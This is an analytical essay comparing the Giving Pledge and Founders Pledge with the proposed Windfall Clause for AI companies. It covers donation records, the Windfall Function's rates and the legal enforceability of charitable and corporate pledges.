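# The Giving Pledge as a Precedent for AI Windfall Commitments

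## The Giving Pledge, Founders Pledge and the Windfall Clause

The Giving Pledge is a public promise by billionaires to give most of their wealth to charity. Warren Buffett, Bill Gates and Melinda French Gates founded it in 2010. Founders Pledge, a charity started in 2015, asks people who own part of a startup to promise to donate a share of what they personally earn when they sell. The Windfall Clause is a proposal that AI companies sign contracts, long before they earn very much, to donate part of their profits if those profits ever become enormous. O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues developed the proposal at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and cited both pledges as precedents in *The Windfall Clause* (2020). AI founders have since made their own pledges. The founders of the AI company Anthropic have promised 80% of their stakes, some $112 billion. *'Voluntary, revocable'*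 (Canelakes, 2026) examined the terms just before the company's planned stock-market listing.

A liquidity event is a sale or stock-market listing that lets founders turn shares into money. Gross world product (GWP) is the world's total economic output in a year. An ex ante commitment is a promise made before anyone knows whether a large gain will come or who will receive it.

| | Giving Pledge | Founders Pledge | Windfall Clause |
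|---|---|---|---|
| Who promises | Billionaires | Start-up founders and investors | AI companies |
| What share | At least half of their wealth | At least 5% of personal proceeds | A rising share of annual profits above 0.1% of GWP |
| When it falls due | During life or by will | At a liquidity event, if one happens | Every year in which profits pass the line |
| To whom | The public at large; the donor picks the charities | Any nonprofits the member picks | A "distributor", which signs the contract and passes the money on |
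| Claimed force | Moral | Personal commitment | Contract |

### The Giving Pledge

The campaign grew out of a dinner that Buffett, Gates and David Rockefeller held for a group of wealthy donors at Rockefeller University in New York on 5 May 2009. The guests spent nearly three hours telling one another how they had come to give. Nobody brought up a pledge that evening, according to *The $600 billion challenge* (Loomis, 2010), the first public account of the campaign, written by a longtime friend of Buffett's. The idea took hold later that year, and the founders tried it out on guests at two more dinners, in New York and California.

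The founders chose the figure of 50% without any calculation. They would have liked to ask for more, but settled on about as much as they thought they could get. Gates called it a "low bar" that would draw in people who might then surprise themselves by giving more. Still, it was far above what rich Americans were giving. Loomis estimated from 2007 tax data that the 400 largest individual taxpayers gave about 11% of their income to charity. Bequests did not make up the gap, since four-fifths of the 38,000 estates that filed tax returns in 2008 left nothing to charity. The $600 billion in the title is half the combined wealth of the 400 richest Americans on the *Forbes* list for 2009.

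The Giving Pledge's terms are deliberately loose. According to its *Frequently asked questions*, anyone may join who has at least $1 billion or would have that much if they had not given it away. Signers make the promise publicly, and many write a letter explaining it, which the campaign posts on its website. The campaign has no pooled fund and says it does not oversee its members. Members choose the causes and the timing, and they may give through their own foundations or through donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts that let donors take the tax deduction immediately and recommend grants later. Political donations do not count. The number of signers grew from 40 in 2010 to more than 250, from 30 countries, by November 2025.

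For example, Buffett (2010) promised in his own letter, *My Philanthropic Pledge*, to give away more than 99% of his wealth during his life or at death, and wrote that his family would "give up nothing we need or want" by doing so. He had already committed his shares in Berkshire Hathaway, his company, to foundations in 2006, so the letter restated an existing plan as a pledge. The Giving Pledge's *In memoriam* records that he died on 1 December 2026, and giving away the rest now depends on his estate.

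The founders never meant the Giving Pledge as a contract. Loomis describes moral obligations that signers would put in writing and take very seriously. An older edition of the pledge's *Frequently Asked Questions*, with figures from May 2024, called it "a moral commitment – not a legally binding one". The campaign has since dropped that sentence and now calls the pledge a "promise", without claiming legal force for it.

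Buffett also argued for deciding early. He told Loomis that people who wait until they are writing a final will in their nineties will have no more brainpower or willpower then than they have today. Founders Pledge has a different reason for seeking early commitments, which is that the money does not exist yet.

### Founders Pledge

A start-up founder can be rich on paper for years and have no money to give away. Founders Pledge therefore makes the donation due only when the founder sells her shares. If she pledges 10% and later receives $20 million for them, she owes charity $2 million. If the company fails, or she never makes money from the shares, the pledge is void. The minimum pledge was originally 2%. It is now 5%, according to Founders Pledge's *FAQ*, and the average pledge is above 10%.

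Members can also let the percentage rise with the proceeds. Under this "Progressive Pledge", a founder might promise 10% of the first $10 million and 50% of the rest, so proceeds of $30 million would produce a gift of $11 million. The Windfall Clause has the same structure, but it applies to a company instead of a founder and has much larger thresholds.

Founders Pledge reached AI circles early. Sam Altman, now chief executive of OpenAI, recommended it to founders when he was president of the start-up investor Y Combinator. In *YC and Founders Pledge*, Altman (2016) counted more than 500 signers, including some from the AI company DeepMind. He wrote that signing took about five minutes and had no effect on a company's other shareholders. Members pledge their own money, so they also need no approval from a board or investors.

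The legal force of the Founders Pledge promise is less clear than that of the Giving Pledge. O'Keefe and colleagues wrote that Founders Pledge "binds" entrepreneurs, in contrast to the nonbinding Giving Pledge. Founders Pledge now uses softer language, describing a "personal commitment" and calling itself an "accountability partner". Whether a court would enforce such a promise depends on the law of charitable gifts.

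### Why a company might sign early

The phrase "windfall clause" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Windfall Clause*, an entry on the effective altruism discussion site EA Forum, credits him with the idea and cites a page of his book *Superintelligence* (2014). His colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute liked the idea but did not pursue it for some years because they were unsure whether directors could lawfully promise away profits that would otherwise go to shareholders. Cullen O'Keefe took up that legal question as an intern in the summer of 2018, he recalled in the Future of Life Institute interview *Distributing the Benefits of AI via the Windfall Clause with Cullen O'Keefe* (2020).

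OpenAI, an obvious candidate to sign such a clause, helped fund the report that followed, alongside several foundations and the European Research Council. By the time it came out, O'Keefe worked at OpenAI and gave an OpenAI address for correspondence. The report also cites OpenAI's "capped-profit" structure of the time as a precedent. Readers can check the arithmetic below themselves, so the funding matters more for the report's judgments, such as the claim that a voluntary promise could make governments less likely to tax a company excessively. The authors also say they support public solutions.

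The case for signing early rests on the promise's expected cost, which is the sum due multiplied by the chance of owing it and discounted for the wait. O'Keefe and colleagues consider a company that in 2019 has a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year by 2060. Under their schedule it would then owe about $488 billion a year, and for simplicity they assume that it does so forever. Discounted at 10% a year, these payments have a present value of $64.9 billion, and multiplying by the 1% chance gives an expected cost of $649 million. For comparison, the largest corporate donor of 2015, the drug company Gilead Sciences, gave $414 million that year (both sums are in 2010 dollars).

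The comparison is rough, with errors in both directions. The paper discounts by multiplying by 0.9 for each year of waiting. The usual method is to divide by 1.1, which gives a cost of about $1.08 billion. But either figure covers the whole promise for all time, while Gilead's covers a single year of donations. So it is probably still true that, for a company with a very small chance of a windfall, the promise costs about as much as ordinary large-scale corporate giving.

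The expected cost rises quickly, though. If the chance of windfall profits is 10% rather than 1%, the paper's method gives $6.5 billion, and an earlier date raises the cost further. *The Windfall Clause* calls the project time-sensitive for this reason, since a company that can clearly foresee the profits has much more to lose by signing. According to the paper, the company would benefit from the day it signs through customer goodwill, easier recruitment of AI researchers, and less exposure to hostile regulation.

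O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a promise that costs companies little can still be valuable to others, because some of the public benefit comes from the promise itself. Countries that expect a share of the gains have less reason to take destabilising steps, even if no company ever pays. In the Future of Life Institute interview, O'Keefe also argued on grounds of fairness that people who did not know whether they would live in a country that industrialised early or late would probably have wanted the gains from the industrial revolution to be divided more equally than they were.

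### The Windfall Function

The Windfall Function sets what a signatory owes. It works like income tax brackets, with a company's profits measured as a share of gross world product (GWP), so the threshold for a windfall rises as the world economy grows. O'Keefe and colleagues count profits before income tax and include those of subsidiaries. They use 1% of GWP as their indicative threshold for windfall profits and present the rates below as an illustration that experts should revise.

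*The Windfall Clause* uses the example of a company that makes a $5 trillion profit in 2060, in a world economy that the OECD projected at $268 trillion. The paper uses that profit figure for ease of calculation and does not claim it is likely.

| Profits as a share of GWP | Rate on profits within the band | Profits within the band | Amount owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% to 0.1% | 0% | $268 billion | $0 |
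| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $2,412 billion | $24.12 billion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $2,320 billion | $464 billion |
| 10% to 100% | 50% | $0 | $0 |
| Total | | $5,000 billion | $488.12 billion |

The company gives up a little under 10% of its profits. Each rate applies only to the profits inside its band, so the total rises smoothly and a company that earns more always keeps more. The average rate is 0.9% for a company whose profits equal 1% of GWP, about 10% at 2% of GWP, and about 18% at 10% of GWP.

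The 1% rate is about the share of profits that a typical large American company already gives to charity, and the 20% rate is a little below the usual corporate tax rate. The 1% band raises little money for its size, but "The Windfall Clause" argues for including it. Small payments would get the company and the distributor used to the arrangement before the sums became large, and a company that had been paying for years would find it harder to argue later that it had never meant to be bound.

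In 2020 O'Keefe and colleagues found only one company with profits above 0.1% of GWP, the state oil producer Saudi Aramco. (A later passage in the same report says no company earned enough to owe anything, apparently by mistake.) Apple, the most profitable technology company in 2018, had profits of about 0.06% of GWP.

AI has changed this. NVIDIA, which designs the chips that much of the AI industry runs on, earned $141.45 billion before tax in the year to 25 January 2026, including $50.4 billion in the last quarter, according to its *Form 8-K* (2026). For the next six months, NVIDIA (2026) reported another $141.4 billion, of which $23.7 billion came from gains on shares it owns in other companies. In November it reported operating income of $77.5 billion for the quarter to 25 October. The latest four quarters total about $269 billion.

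Suppose that GWP is roughly $120 trillion. The 0.1% threshold would then be $120 billion, and Nvidia, had it signed, would owe 1% of the $149 billion it earned above that, or about $1.5 billion. It would owe between $1.4 billion and $1.6 billion if GWP were anywhere from $110 trillion to $130 trillion. Alphabet, Microsoft and Apple would each start to owe money once their annual pre-tax profit passed about $120 billion, and a company that earned $150 billion would owe $300 million.

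So a technology company's profits can now reach the lowest band that requires payment. The 20% band is still hypothetical, since it would begin at $1.2 trillion, about four and a half times what Nvidia earns. O'Keefe and colleagues thought profits were unlikely ever to jump quickly from the bottom band to the third, and counted on the years in between for practice. But Nvidia's pre-tax profit, $84 billion in the year to January 2025, more than tripled in the following 21 months, which suggests that the practice period could be short. A clause for AI developers might not have covered Nvidia, though, since its profits come mostly from selling hardware to them.

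A company could also pay in shares, by issuing new ones to a nonprofit once the company's profits or market value passed a set level. If a company with 900 shares issued 100 more to a nonprofit, the nonprofit would own a tenth of the company and receive a tenth of all later dividends, at the expense of the other shareholders. *The Windfall Clause* suggests using contingent convertible bonds, which the nonprofit would hold from the start but could convert into shares only after the windfall arrived.

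*The Windfall Clause* also considers using market value instead of profits as the measure. Managers would find it hard to push market value down without angering shareholders. But a company might owe money in a year when it made no profit. Paying in shares would soften this, since issuing them takes no cash.

### What the proposal takes from the pledges

O'Keefe and colleagues discuss personal philanthropy in only two paragraphs. They first argue that many people expect the very rich to share much of their fortune, and criticise those who keep it. The Gateses helped to shape that norm, and the Giving Pledge came out of it. The Clause "applies this expectation of wealthy people to especially profitable firms". O'Keefe and colleagues then argue that people give more when they commit before the money arrives, partly because parting with money they already have feels like a loss. They concede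 that experiments on individuals may not apply to companies as such, but suggest that they apply to the people who make a company's decisions.

The chapter makes modest use of the precedent, to make the Clause look less strange than it does at first sight. The passage gives no figures for what signers had paid by 2020, but the first step doesn't depend on them, since people can expect billionaires to be generous whether or not they are. To judge whether companies would sign and then pay, a reader has to look at how the cases differ.

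The most obvious difference is who owns the money. Buffett gave away his own shares, and Altman could recommend Founders Pledge to start-ups on the grounds that their other shareholders would not notice. The Windfall Clause, by contrast, draws on profits that belong to all the shareholders, most of whom promised nothing and would get none of the personal credit. The directors who sign it also have legal duties to the company.

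The Giving Pledge shows a norm of giving among the rich, but it accepts people who are already billionaires. For most of their fortune it isn't an ex ante commitment, so it can't support the claim that early promises are easier to make. Founders Pledge can, at least for members who join years before a sale. They promise money they do not yet have, though usually a much smaller share of it than Giving Pledge signatories do.

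The Giving Pledge and the Windfall Clause differ most in what happens if a signer has second thoughts. A Giving Pledge member can choose the recipient, put off the gift until death, or quietly do nothing. A company under the Clause would owe a sum set by formula, every year, to a distributor that holds a contract. In the Future of Life Institute interview, O'Keefe argued, among other reasons for the Clause, that if it can be made binding, it would help outsiders tell a company with a credible commitment to sharing the benefits of AI from one that merely professes it. Because nobody can enforce the Giving Pledge, its hundreds of signatures are weak evidence that anyone would sign an enforceable commitment.

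Some of the report's other precedents come closer on these points. In one, the promise came from a company. Google announced before its 2004 stock-market listing that it would contribute about 1% of its equity and profits to a foundation, and it followed through in 2005. Another is both contractual and conditional on a gain that may never come. American local governments that subsidise sports stadiums sometimes write a windfall clause into the contract, which gives the public a share if the owner later sells the team at a large gain. But the owner agrees to this in return for a subsidy, while an AI company would be signing for goodwill.

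## What pledgers have given, and what experiments on pledging show

The Giving Pledge does not track what its members give, so outsiders have had to estimate it. The most detailed attempt is *The Giving Pledge at 15* (Collins, DeVaan and colleagues, 2025), from the Institute for Policy Studies, a progressive think tank in Washington. It estimates the wealth and lifetime donations of the 57 American individuals, couples and families who signed in 2010. Its wealth figures come from *Forbes*, and its donation figures come from foundation tax returns, lists of large gifts, press releases and news reports.

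### The living signers

Collins and colleagues measure progress by dividing a signer's gifts by the sum of those gifts and the signer's remaining wealth. John and Laura Arnold, for example, have given about $4.76 billion and have $2.93 billion left, so they have given away 62%. The 32 original signers who are still billionaires have given away 17.8% on average, and only the Arnolds have given away more than half. To reach half today, the other 31 would have to give another $367 billion, nearly as much as all individuals in the United States give to charity in a year.

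Pledgers' giving varies enormously around the average. Buffett and Larry Ellison, the co-founder of the software company Oracle, both signed in 2010 and were each worth $162 billion in April 2025, but Buffett had given about $55 billion and Ellison just over $1 billion. The table applies the same formula to some of the estimates in *The Giving Pledge at 15*.

| Signer | Remaining wealth | Estimated gifts | Share given away |
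|---|---|---|---|
| John and Laura Arnold | $2.93 billion | $4.76 billion | 62% |
| MacKenzie Scott (signed 2019) | $24 billion | $19 billion | 44% |
| George Lucas and Mellody Hobson | $4.7 billion | $3.6 billion | 43% |
| Bill Gates and Melinda French Gates | $136 billion | $58 billion | 30% |
| Warren Buffett | $162 billion | $55 billion | 25% |
| Larry Ellison | $162 billion | $1 billion | Under 1% |

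Most of these fortunes have grown faster than their owners have given them away. The 32 fortunes are together worth $908 billion, 283% more than in 2010, or 166% more after inflation. This is a compound growth rate of about 9.4% a year, or 6.7% after inflation. Collins and colleagues put it at almost 19% a year because they divide the total increase of 283% by 15 years, which ignores compounding.

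These rates are net of gifts, because *Forbes* valued the fortunes after the money had left them. To keep their wealth from growing, the 32 would have had to give away roughly another 9% of it every year, or nearly $80 billion a year on $908 billion. All 57 original signers have given an estimated $206 billion over their lifetimes.

Scott shows how hard it is to catch up. She received $38 billion in her 2019 divorce from Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, and had given away almost half that amount, nearly $19 billion, by the end of 2024. But because her remaining shares kept rising in value, she was still at only 44%.

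The same thing has happened to the group. The 32 were worth about $237 billion when they signed. The $367 billion shortfall implies that they have given about $175 billion, because a signer who has given less than half must still give half the difference between remaining wealth and past gifts. In cash terms, they have given nearly three-quarters of their 2010 wealth, although some of those gifts came before 2010. If they had promised half of what they owned when they signed, they would probably have given most of the money by now. Founders Pledge and the Windfall Clause avoid this problem by taking a share of money as it comes in.

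The study may well understate what signers have given. Donor-advised funds do not have to name their donors, and some signers give through private companies that disclose only what they choose to. Ken Langone, a co-founder of Home Depot, and his wife Elaine prefer to give anonymously. Collins and colleagues acknowledge that their record is incomplete for these reasons.

The formula also understates the share given by people who gave early, because it counts a gift at its value on the day it was made and remaining wealth at today's prices. In 2006 Buffett set aside shares that made up 83% of his fortune, to be handed over gradually, but nineteen years later the formula put him at 25%. The venture capitalist John Doerr and his wife Anne put $34 million into their foundation, mostly in shares of fast-growing companies such as Amazon and Google, and the foundation has since made an estimated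 $583 million in grants.

The choice of the 32 also matters because they are the original signers who remained billionaires. Another 11 are alive but no longer billionaires, and Collins and colleagues think seven of them lost that status largely because of their giving. One of the seven is David Green, who founded the craft-store chain Hobby Lobby. By the study's own account, he and his wife gave away ownership of the company, which would probably put them well past giving half their wealth. A Fortune (2026) article reported that only one living couple among the original 57 had given away half their wealth, but the calculation behind that claim covers only the 32.

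Living pledgers have not broken their promise, since they can still keep it in their wills. Buffett always planned to do much of his giving that way, and in 2024 he said the rest of his estate would go to a charitable trust run by his children. Since his death, his estate has become the largest test of the pledge so far.

### The signers who have died

Signers have until death to fulfill the pledge, so those who have died are a better test of whether it is kept. Collins and colleagues count 22 in the United States, including signers from every year. Eight gave away at least half of their wealth, in life or by will, and the average was 43%. Only Chuck Feeney, a founder of the retailer Duty Free Shoppers, gave away everything, about $8 billion.

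These numbers are approximate and don't quite add up. Eight people kept the pledge and 13 did not, which makes 21, not 22. The 22 were supposedly worth $43.4 billion at death, but the 14 of them who signed in 2010 were worth $59 billion. Some estates are also unsettled, including the largest, that of Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen. He died in 2018 with $20 billion, having given away $2 billion. His estate has given almost $1 billion more to his foundation, and it may take years to learn what happens to the rest.

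Some of the shortfalls came from ordinary estate planning. David Rockefeller, who co-hosted the dinner that led to the Giving Pledge, was worth $3.3 billion when he died in 2017. Most of it was in trusts for his children, which left about $700 million for charity. Including his lifetime gifts, he gave away about a third. Albert Lee Ueltschi, who made his money in aviation training, had moved about half of his assets into trusts for his heirs before he died in 2012. His will also left charities nothing if there was no federal estate tax when he died. There had been none in 2010, but Congress had since restored it, so the charities were paid.

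Both men's families could say they gave generously from what was left in the estate. But a pledge of "half of my wealth" gives charity much less if the donor can first decide what counts as wealth. A company that owed a share of its profits could similarly influence what counts as profit. The Windfall Clause would count the profits of subsidiaries, which prevents the most obvious way of doing this, but a company might still shift income to a business it does not formally own.

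### Where the money went

About 80% of the $206 billion, or $164 billion, went to the donors' own private foundations. Collins and colleagues traced another $5 billion to donor-advised funds and consider that an undercount. In both cases, working charities may wait years for the money.

The delay matters more at some foundations than at others. US law requires private foundations to pay out 5% of their assets a year. The foundations of the living original signers held $120 billion in 2023 and had a median payout of 9.2%, so the typical one paid out more than the minimum. However, payout can include salaries as well as grants. Over five years the foundation of Steve Case, the founder of America Online, made less than $900,000 in grants while paying about $1.6 million to its trustees and best-paid staff. Anyone designing an organization to distribute windfall money would have to decide whether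 to count such costs as giving.

### What the critics and defenders make of it

Collins and colleagues call the pledge "unfulfilled, unfulfillable, and not our ticket to a fairer, better future". The institute campaigns for higher taxes on wealth and faster payouts from foundations, and eJewishPhilanthropy describes it as generally critical of the policies that have allowed such fortunes to exist. The figures come mostly from public records, and anyone can download them, so the institute's politics affect its wording more than its data. "Unfulfillable" is an overstatement, because the Arnolds and eight pledgers who have died have fulfilled the pledge. Collins told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that he did not want the pledge to shut down.

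Taryn Jensen, the Giving Pledge's interim head, responded to critics by saying that many signers had already met their commitments and that others were working on it. She also credited the pledge with building "norms where few existed" (Angelo, 2026, *Peter Thiel is actively convincing billionaires to abandon The Giving Pledge*). In March 2026, Buffett called the campaign "quite a success" and said that he was still quietly recruiting (Shibu, 2026, *Warren Buffett Defends the Giving Pledge as ‘Billionaire Backlash’ Grows*). But French Gates answered "No" when asked whether the signers had given enough (Fortune, 2025).

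Neither side's figures show whether the pledge caused any of the giving. The study has no comparison group of similar billionaires who did not sign, so a signer who gave away 60% might have given as much without the pledge, and one who gave 10% might otherwise have given nothing. When *The Chronicle of Philanthropy* looked into the pledge's effects in 2019, the Gates Foundation, whose staff support the campaign, had never formally evaluated it. The *Chronicle* noted that some signers had been giving heavily long before they joined. Ted Turner, the founder of CNN, committed $1 billion to United Nations causes in 1997, about a third of his wealth at the time and most of what he is known to have given.

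The financier George Soros never signed, but *Forbes* estimates that he has given away 76% of his fortune, compared with 30% for Buffett, according to *Fortune*'s 2026 article. His example shows that people can give very large amounts without a pledge, but one case is weak evidence about the effect of signing. To estimate that effect, a researcher would have to match signers with non-signers of similar age, wealth and past generosity, and compare how their giving changed. Even that comparison would miss any influence the campaign had on people who never joined.

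### Fewer signers and some withdrawals

About 14% of American billionaires signed the Giving Pledge in 2010. By Collins and colleagues' count, signers made up just under 13% in 2025, when there were more than twice as many American billionaires. If the pledge had established a strong norm, one might expect that share to have grown.

New sign-ups have also slowed. *The New York Times* counted 113 families in the first five years, 72 in the next five and 43 in the five after that, according to The American Bazaar. Only four joined in 2024, but Angelo counted 14 in 2025. Some slowing is natural, since the most willing donors tend to join first.

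Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, signed the pledge in 2019 and quietly withdrew in 2024. Ellison has "amended" his pledge so he can put money into for-profit efforts, according to Newser's *Billionaires Are Starting to Cool to the Giving Pledge*. The investor Peter Thiel has urged about a dozen signers to leave and says most of those he has spoken to regret joining. Thiel says he told Elon Musk that Musk's money would otherwise go to left-wing nonprofits chosen by Gates, but members choose their own causes.

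The economist Tyler Cowen called the departures "good news" (Cowen 2026), and Shibu describes a wider disagreement over whether billionaires do more good by giving or by building businesses. That disagreement is a particular risk for a promise by an AI company. The company's leaders may sincerely come to believe that their next product will do more for the world than a donation would, and they can act on that belief if they can rewrite the promise.

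### What Founders Pledge members have paid

Founders Pledge is easier to follow than the Giving Pledge because it publishes totals. By 2022 its members had pledged more than $8 billion and donated over $890 million, according to EA Funds. Founders Pledge's *Maximize Your Impact This Giving Season* later put the totals at more than $11.5 billion pledged and over $1.5 billion donated. Donations passed $2 billion around the organisation's tenth anniversary in 2025, according to its *5 Moments of Progress We’re Proud Of*.

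Founders Pledge members had paid about 11% of the pledged sum at the first count and 13% at the second. Most of the pledged money depends on company sales that have not happened, so the unpaid 87% does not measure broken promises. Some of those companies will fail, which voids the pledge. New pledges also keep raising the total. In 2025, Founders Pledge recorded $1.5 billion in new pledges and $359 million in contributions.

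A fair measure would compare donations with the amount due from members who have already sold their shares. The published totals don't list that amount separately, so they can't show how often founders pay once they have sold. They do show that a promise made before the money arrives can lead to substantial donations.

Founders Pledge members may give through their own foundations or through a donor-advised fund that the organisation runs. In 2025 the organisation counted the full $359 million as money moved to the "charitable sector", but reported $297 million in grants. The difference suggests that some of the money was still in donors' accounts, as with much of the Giving Pledge's total.

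Even people who work on pledges see a problem with follow-through. In an opinion piece for Fortune (2026), the founder of Founders Pledge and a co-author wrote that the Giving Pledge's record "looks underwhelming". They blamed the systems for giving away large sums, which they said were widening the gap between donors' intentions and their actions. They advise wealthy technology donors, so they have an interest in that diagnosis. But their diagnosis is consistent with the difference between a founder who receives cash on a known date and has an adviser ready, and a billionaire who has until death to decide.

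### Experiments on pledging

The 2020 case for the Windfall Clause relied partly on loss aversion, since people give up money more easily before they have it. But once a founder sells her shares, she has the money, and paying will feel like a loss if she can still back out. Loss aversion is therefore a reason to expect larger promises from people who commit early, but it is a reason to expect larger payments only if something keeps them from backing out.

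The economists James Andreoni and Marta Serra-Garcia of the University of California, San Diego, asked in *The Pledging Puzzle* (2020) why a charity would want nonbinding pledges if people often go back on them. They developed an answer in a theoretical model and tested it in an experiment. They concluded that people who choose to pledge differ in their motives from those who don't, so pledges give the charity information it can use to treat the two groups differently. In the experiment, thanking people who had chosen to pledge significantly reduced the number who later backed out.

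This result supports one doubt about the Giving Pledge. If pledging sorts people by motives they already have, then signers' generosity is weak evidence that signing made them generous. The result also suggests that a pledge without legal force can still be useful if somebody follows up on it. The Giving Pledge's gatherings and Founders Pledge's advisers may provide some of that follow-up.

Andreoni and Serra-Garcia ran two experiments that followed people over time as they made decisions about real donations. Many donors preferred to keep the option of changing their minds, although economists usually expect people who don't trust their future selves to want a commitment, such as a savings account that they can't withdraw from early. A substantial minority showed the opposite inconsistency, which Andreoni and Serra-Garcia attribute to a temptation to give.

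The demand for flexibility is awkward for the Windfall Clause, which is meant to be a binding contract. Some people who would make a revocable pledge may refuse a binding one because they want to be able to withdraw. The Anthropic founders' pledge, which Canelakes describes as "voluntary, revocable", allows them to do so.

The experiments are limited evidence about how billionaires or companies would behave. Someone making a small donation doesn't have to consider estate tax, heirs or control of a business, all of which shaped what the Giving Pledge's signers did. A company's directors might feel a loss of profits less personally than a donor feels the loss of her own cash, or they might resist it more because their jobs depended on it. The experiments make it plausible that early promises attract people who later want to back out, and the withdrawals from the Giving Pledge show that this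 can happen even when billions of dollars are involved. But the fact that a thank-you can persuade a small donor to keep a promise is almost no evidence about whether a company would hand over $488 billion a year.

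## Whether such promises can be enforced: legal analysis and models of incentives

A court can sometimes make a donor keep a promise to give. American courts usually enforce a promise only if the other side gives something in return (consideration), and a promised gift has none. The main exception is promissory estoppel, which can make a promise binding because someone foreseeably relied on it. If a university starts building a library because a donor promised to pay for it, the donor may owe the money.

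### Ordinary charitable pledges

Charities can enforce a promised gift more easily than friends or relatives can. The Restatement (Second) of Contracts is a summary of American contract law that many courts follow. Its section 90(2) makes a charitable subscription (a promise to donate) binding without proof that the charity relied on it. In one of the Restatement's examples, a donor promises a university $100,000 in five annual payments and dies after making two. The university continued its fundraising campaign, which is enough to require the donor's estate to pay the rest.

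To enforce a charitable pledge, California and New York still require consideration or some action in reliance on the promise. In California, a charity can provide consideration by promising to name a building or scholarship fund after the donor (Park, 2015, *Enforceability of Charitable Pledges*). The charity can show reliance if the donor should have known that it would hire contractors and break ground. A 2009 proposal to make every written pledge to a charity enforceable in California never became law.

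In practice, states differ less than they appear to, because judges tend to find consideration or reliance when a charity needs it. *Charitable Pledges* (Drennan 2015) lists some of the theories they have used. One is that a donor's promise is binding because other donors also pledged. Another is that the charity gives something in return by using the money for charitable purposes, which it has to do anyway. English courts reject such reasoning and treat these pledges as unenforceable gifts.

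Drennan found that about 95% of standard American pledge forms do not make clear whether the pledge is legally binding, and 85% give no indication. He considers this unfair and would enforce a pledge only under the ordinary rules of contract and estoppel, or on clear and convincing evidence that the donor meant to be bound. Under current law, however, vague wording usually helps the charity.

### The Giving Pledge and Founders Pledge

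Signers of the Giving Pledge choose their own recipients, so no charity can say that a signer promised it anything. The campaign has also called the pledge "a moral commitment" and not a legal one, so a charity that spent money in the hope of a signer's donation could hardly argue that its reliance was reasonable.

According to Drennan, a charity's directors probably have a legal duty to sue a donor who misses payments on an ordinary pledge. Nobody has that duty under the Giving Pledge. A signer who also promised $50 million to a named hospital could well owe the money, but only because of that second promise.

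It is harder to tell whether Founders Pledge commitments are enforceable. EA Funds once wrote that every member makes "a legally binding pledge", and CharityJob's *About Founders Pledge*, a recruitment profile from when members had pledged just over $3 billion, used the same words. Founders Pledge now describes a "personal commitment", which leaves open whether a court could enforce it, and its FAQ refers members to their own advisers for legal questions. Softer wording on a website would not release a member who had already signed a binding agreement, so early members may have stronger legal obligations than recent ones.

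A Founders Pledge commitment at least has a counterparty, because members sign with Founders Pledge, itself a charity. They can choose the recipients later, as Altman explained to start-ups in 2016. Founders Pledge could argue that its free advice is consideration, or that it hired advisers in reliance on the pledges. It would have more trouble showing a loss, since members may give everything to their own foundations.

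### Who could enforce the Windfall Clause

The Windfall Clause would avoid these gaps, because the distributor that signs it would have a claim to a definite sum and a strong reason to sue. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that the distributor promise something in return, such as setting up charitable programmes and publicising the company's part in them. The Clause would then be an ordinary contract. *New Sequence—Towards a worldwide, watertight Windfall Clause*, by John Bridge, then a law student, examines how the Clause would work outside the United States. Bridge writes that American courts do not ask whether the two sides' promises are of equal value, so a payment of $1 would be enough.

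If the distributor promised nothing, it could still rely on section 90 in most American states. In California and New York it could point to the cost of setting itself up to receive the money. In England it could not sue on promissory estoppel, which works there only as a defence. Since consideration is so easy to provide, there is little reason to draft the Clause as a pure gift.

### Whether directors may sign

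Directors must act in the interests of the company, and a shareholder could argue that promising away profits breaches that duty. O'Keefe and colleagues concentrate on Delaware, where a large share of major American corporations are incorporated. Under the business judgment rule, Delaware courts rarely second-guess a decision that directors made carefully and without a personal stake. Directors may also give company money to charity for benefits as vague as goodwill.

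Delaware also requires corporate gifts to be reasonable in size, and its courts take guidance from federal tax law, which lets companies deduct gifts of up to 10% of taxable income. The only Delaware case on this point is *Sullivan v. Hammer*, about a company's donations to a museum. One side valued the gift at 7% of the company's net income and the other at 15% to 17%. The court approved it without deciding which figure was right. O'Keefe and colleagues found no modern American case in which a court struck down a corporate donation, but there have been only a few challenges, and none involved anything like the Clause.

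"The Windfall Clause" mainly argues that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost on the day the directors sign, and compares the promise to stock options. Investors valued Facebook at $100 million in 2005, and later that year the company gave its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, options that eventually earned him more than $5.3 billion before tax. That would have been absurd pay for a company of Facebook's size in 2005, but nobody knew then what the options would be worth. The analogy is good on timing but weaker on what the company gets in return. Options reward the person whose work might make them valuable, while the body that distributes a windfall does nothing to bring it about.

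A shareholder who objected would also have to act quickly. Delaware courts generally allow three years for a claim that directors breached their duties, counted from the original decision. In *Kahn v. Seaboard Corp.*, a shareholder sued in 1990 over a 1986 contract to charter seven ships for ten years. He argued that each payment under the contract was a new wrong. The court held that the only possible wrong was signing it, so he was too late. By the same logic, a shareholder who first noticed the Clause when the windfall arrived would probably have no case.

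Even a shareholder who sued in time might not stop the payments, because courts are reluctant to cancel the contract rights of an innocent third party. A Delaware judge let a merger between the pipeline companies El Paso and Kinder Morgan go ahead for this reason, although he thought the shareholders' complaint would probably succeed. But in the *Revlon* takeover case, the court blocked a deal in which the other party had helped shut out a rival bidder. A distributor that a company's own managers created and staffed might therefore get less protection than an independent one.

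### How the expected cost changes

The legal argument depends on the promise being cheap when the directors make it. The 2020 example assumes a 1% chance of owing $488 billion a year from 2060, which the usual discounting, at 10%, converts to an expected cost of $1.08 billion. The promise is cheap only because the payments are unlikely and far off, since they would be worth $5.37 trillion on the day the first one fell due.

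The table applies the same calculation to other dates and probabilities, in 2010 dollars.

| Years until the first payment | 1% chance | 10% chance | 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | $1.1 billion | $10.8 billion | $54 billion |
| 20 | $8 billion | $80 billion | $399 billion |
| 10 | $21 billion | $207 billion | $1,035 billion |

With a 10% chance of a windfall and 20 years to wait, the promise costs nearly 200 times what the largest corporate donor gave in 2015. Directors could no longer defend it as ordinary corporate giving. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that a company with better prospects could promise a smaller share. They also argue that the Clause could partly replace heavy taxes or expropriation that a company with a windfall might otherwise face. That depends on governments taking the Clause into account, which they would not be obliged to do.

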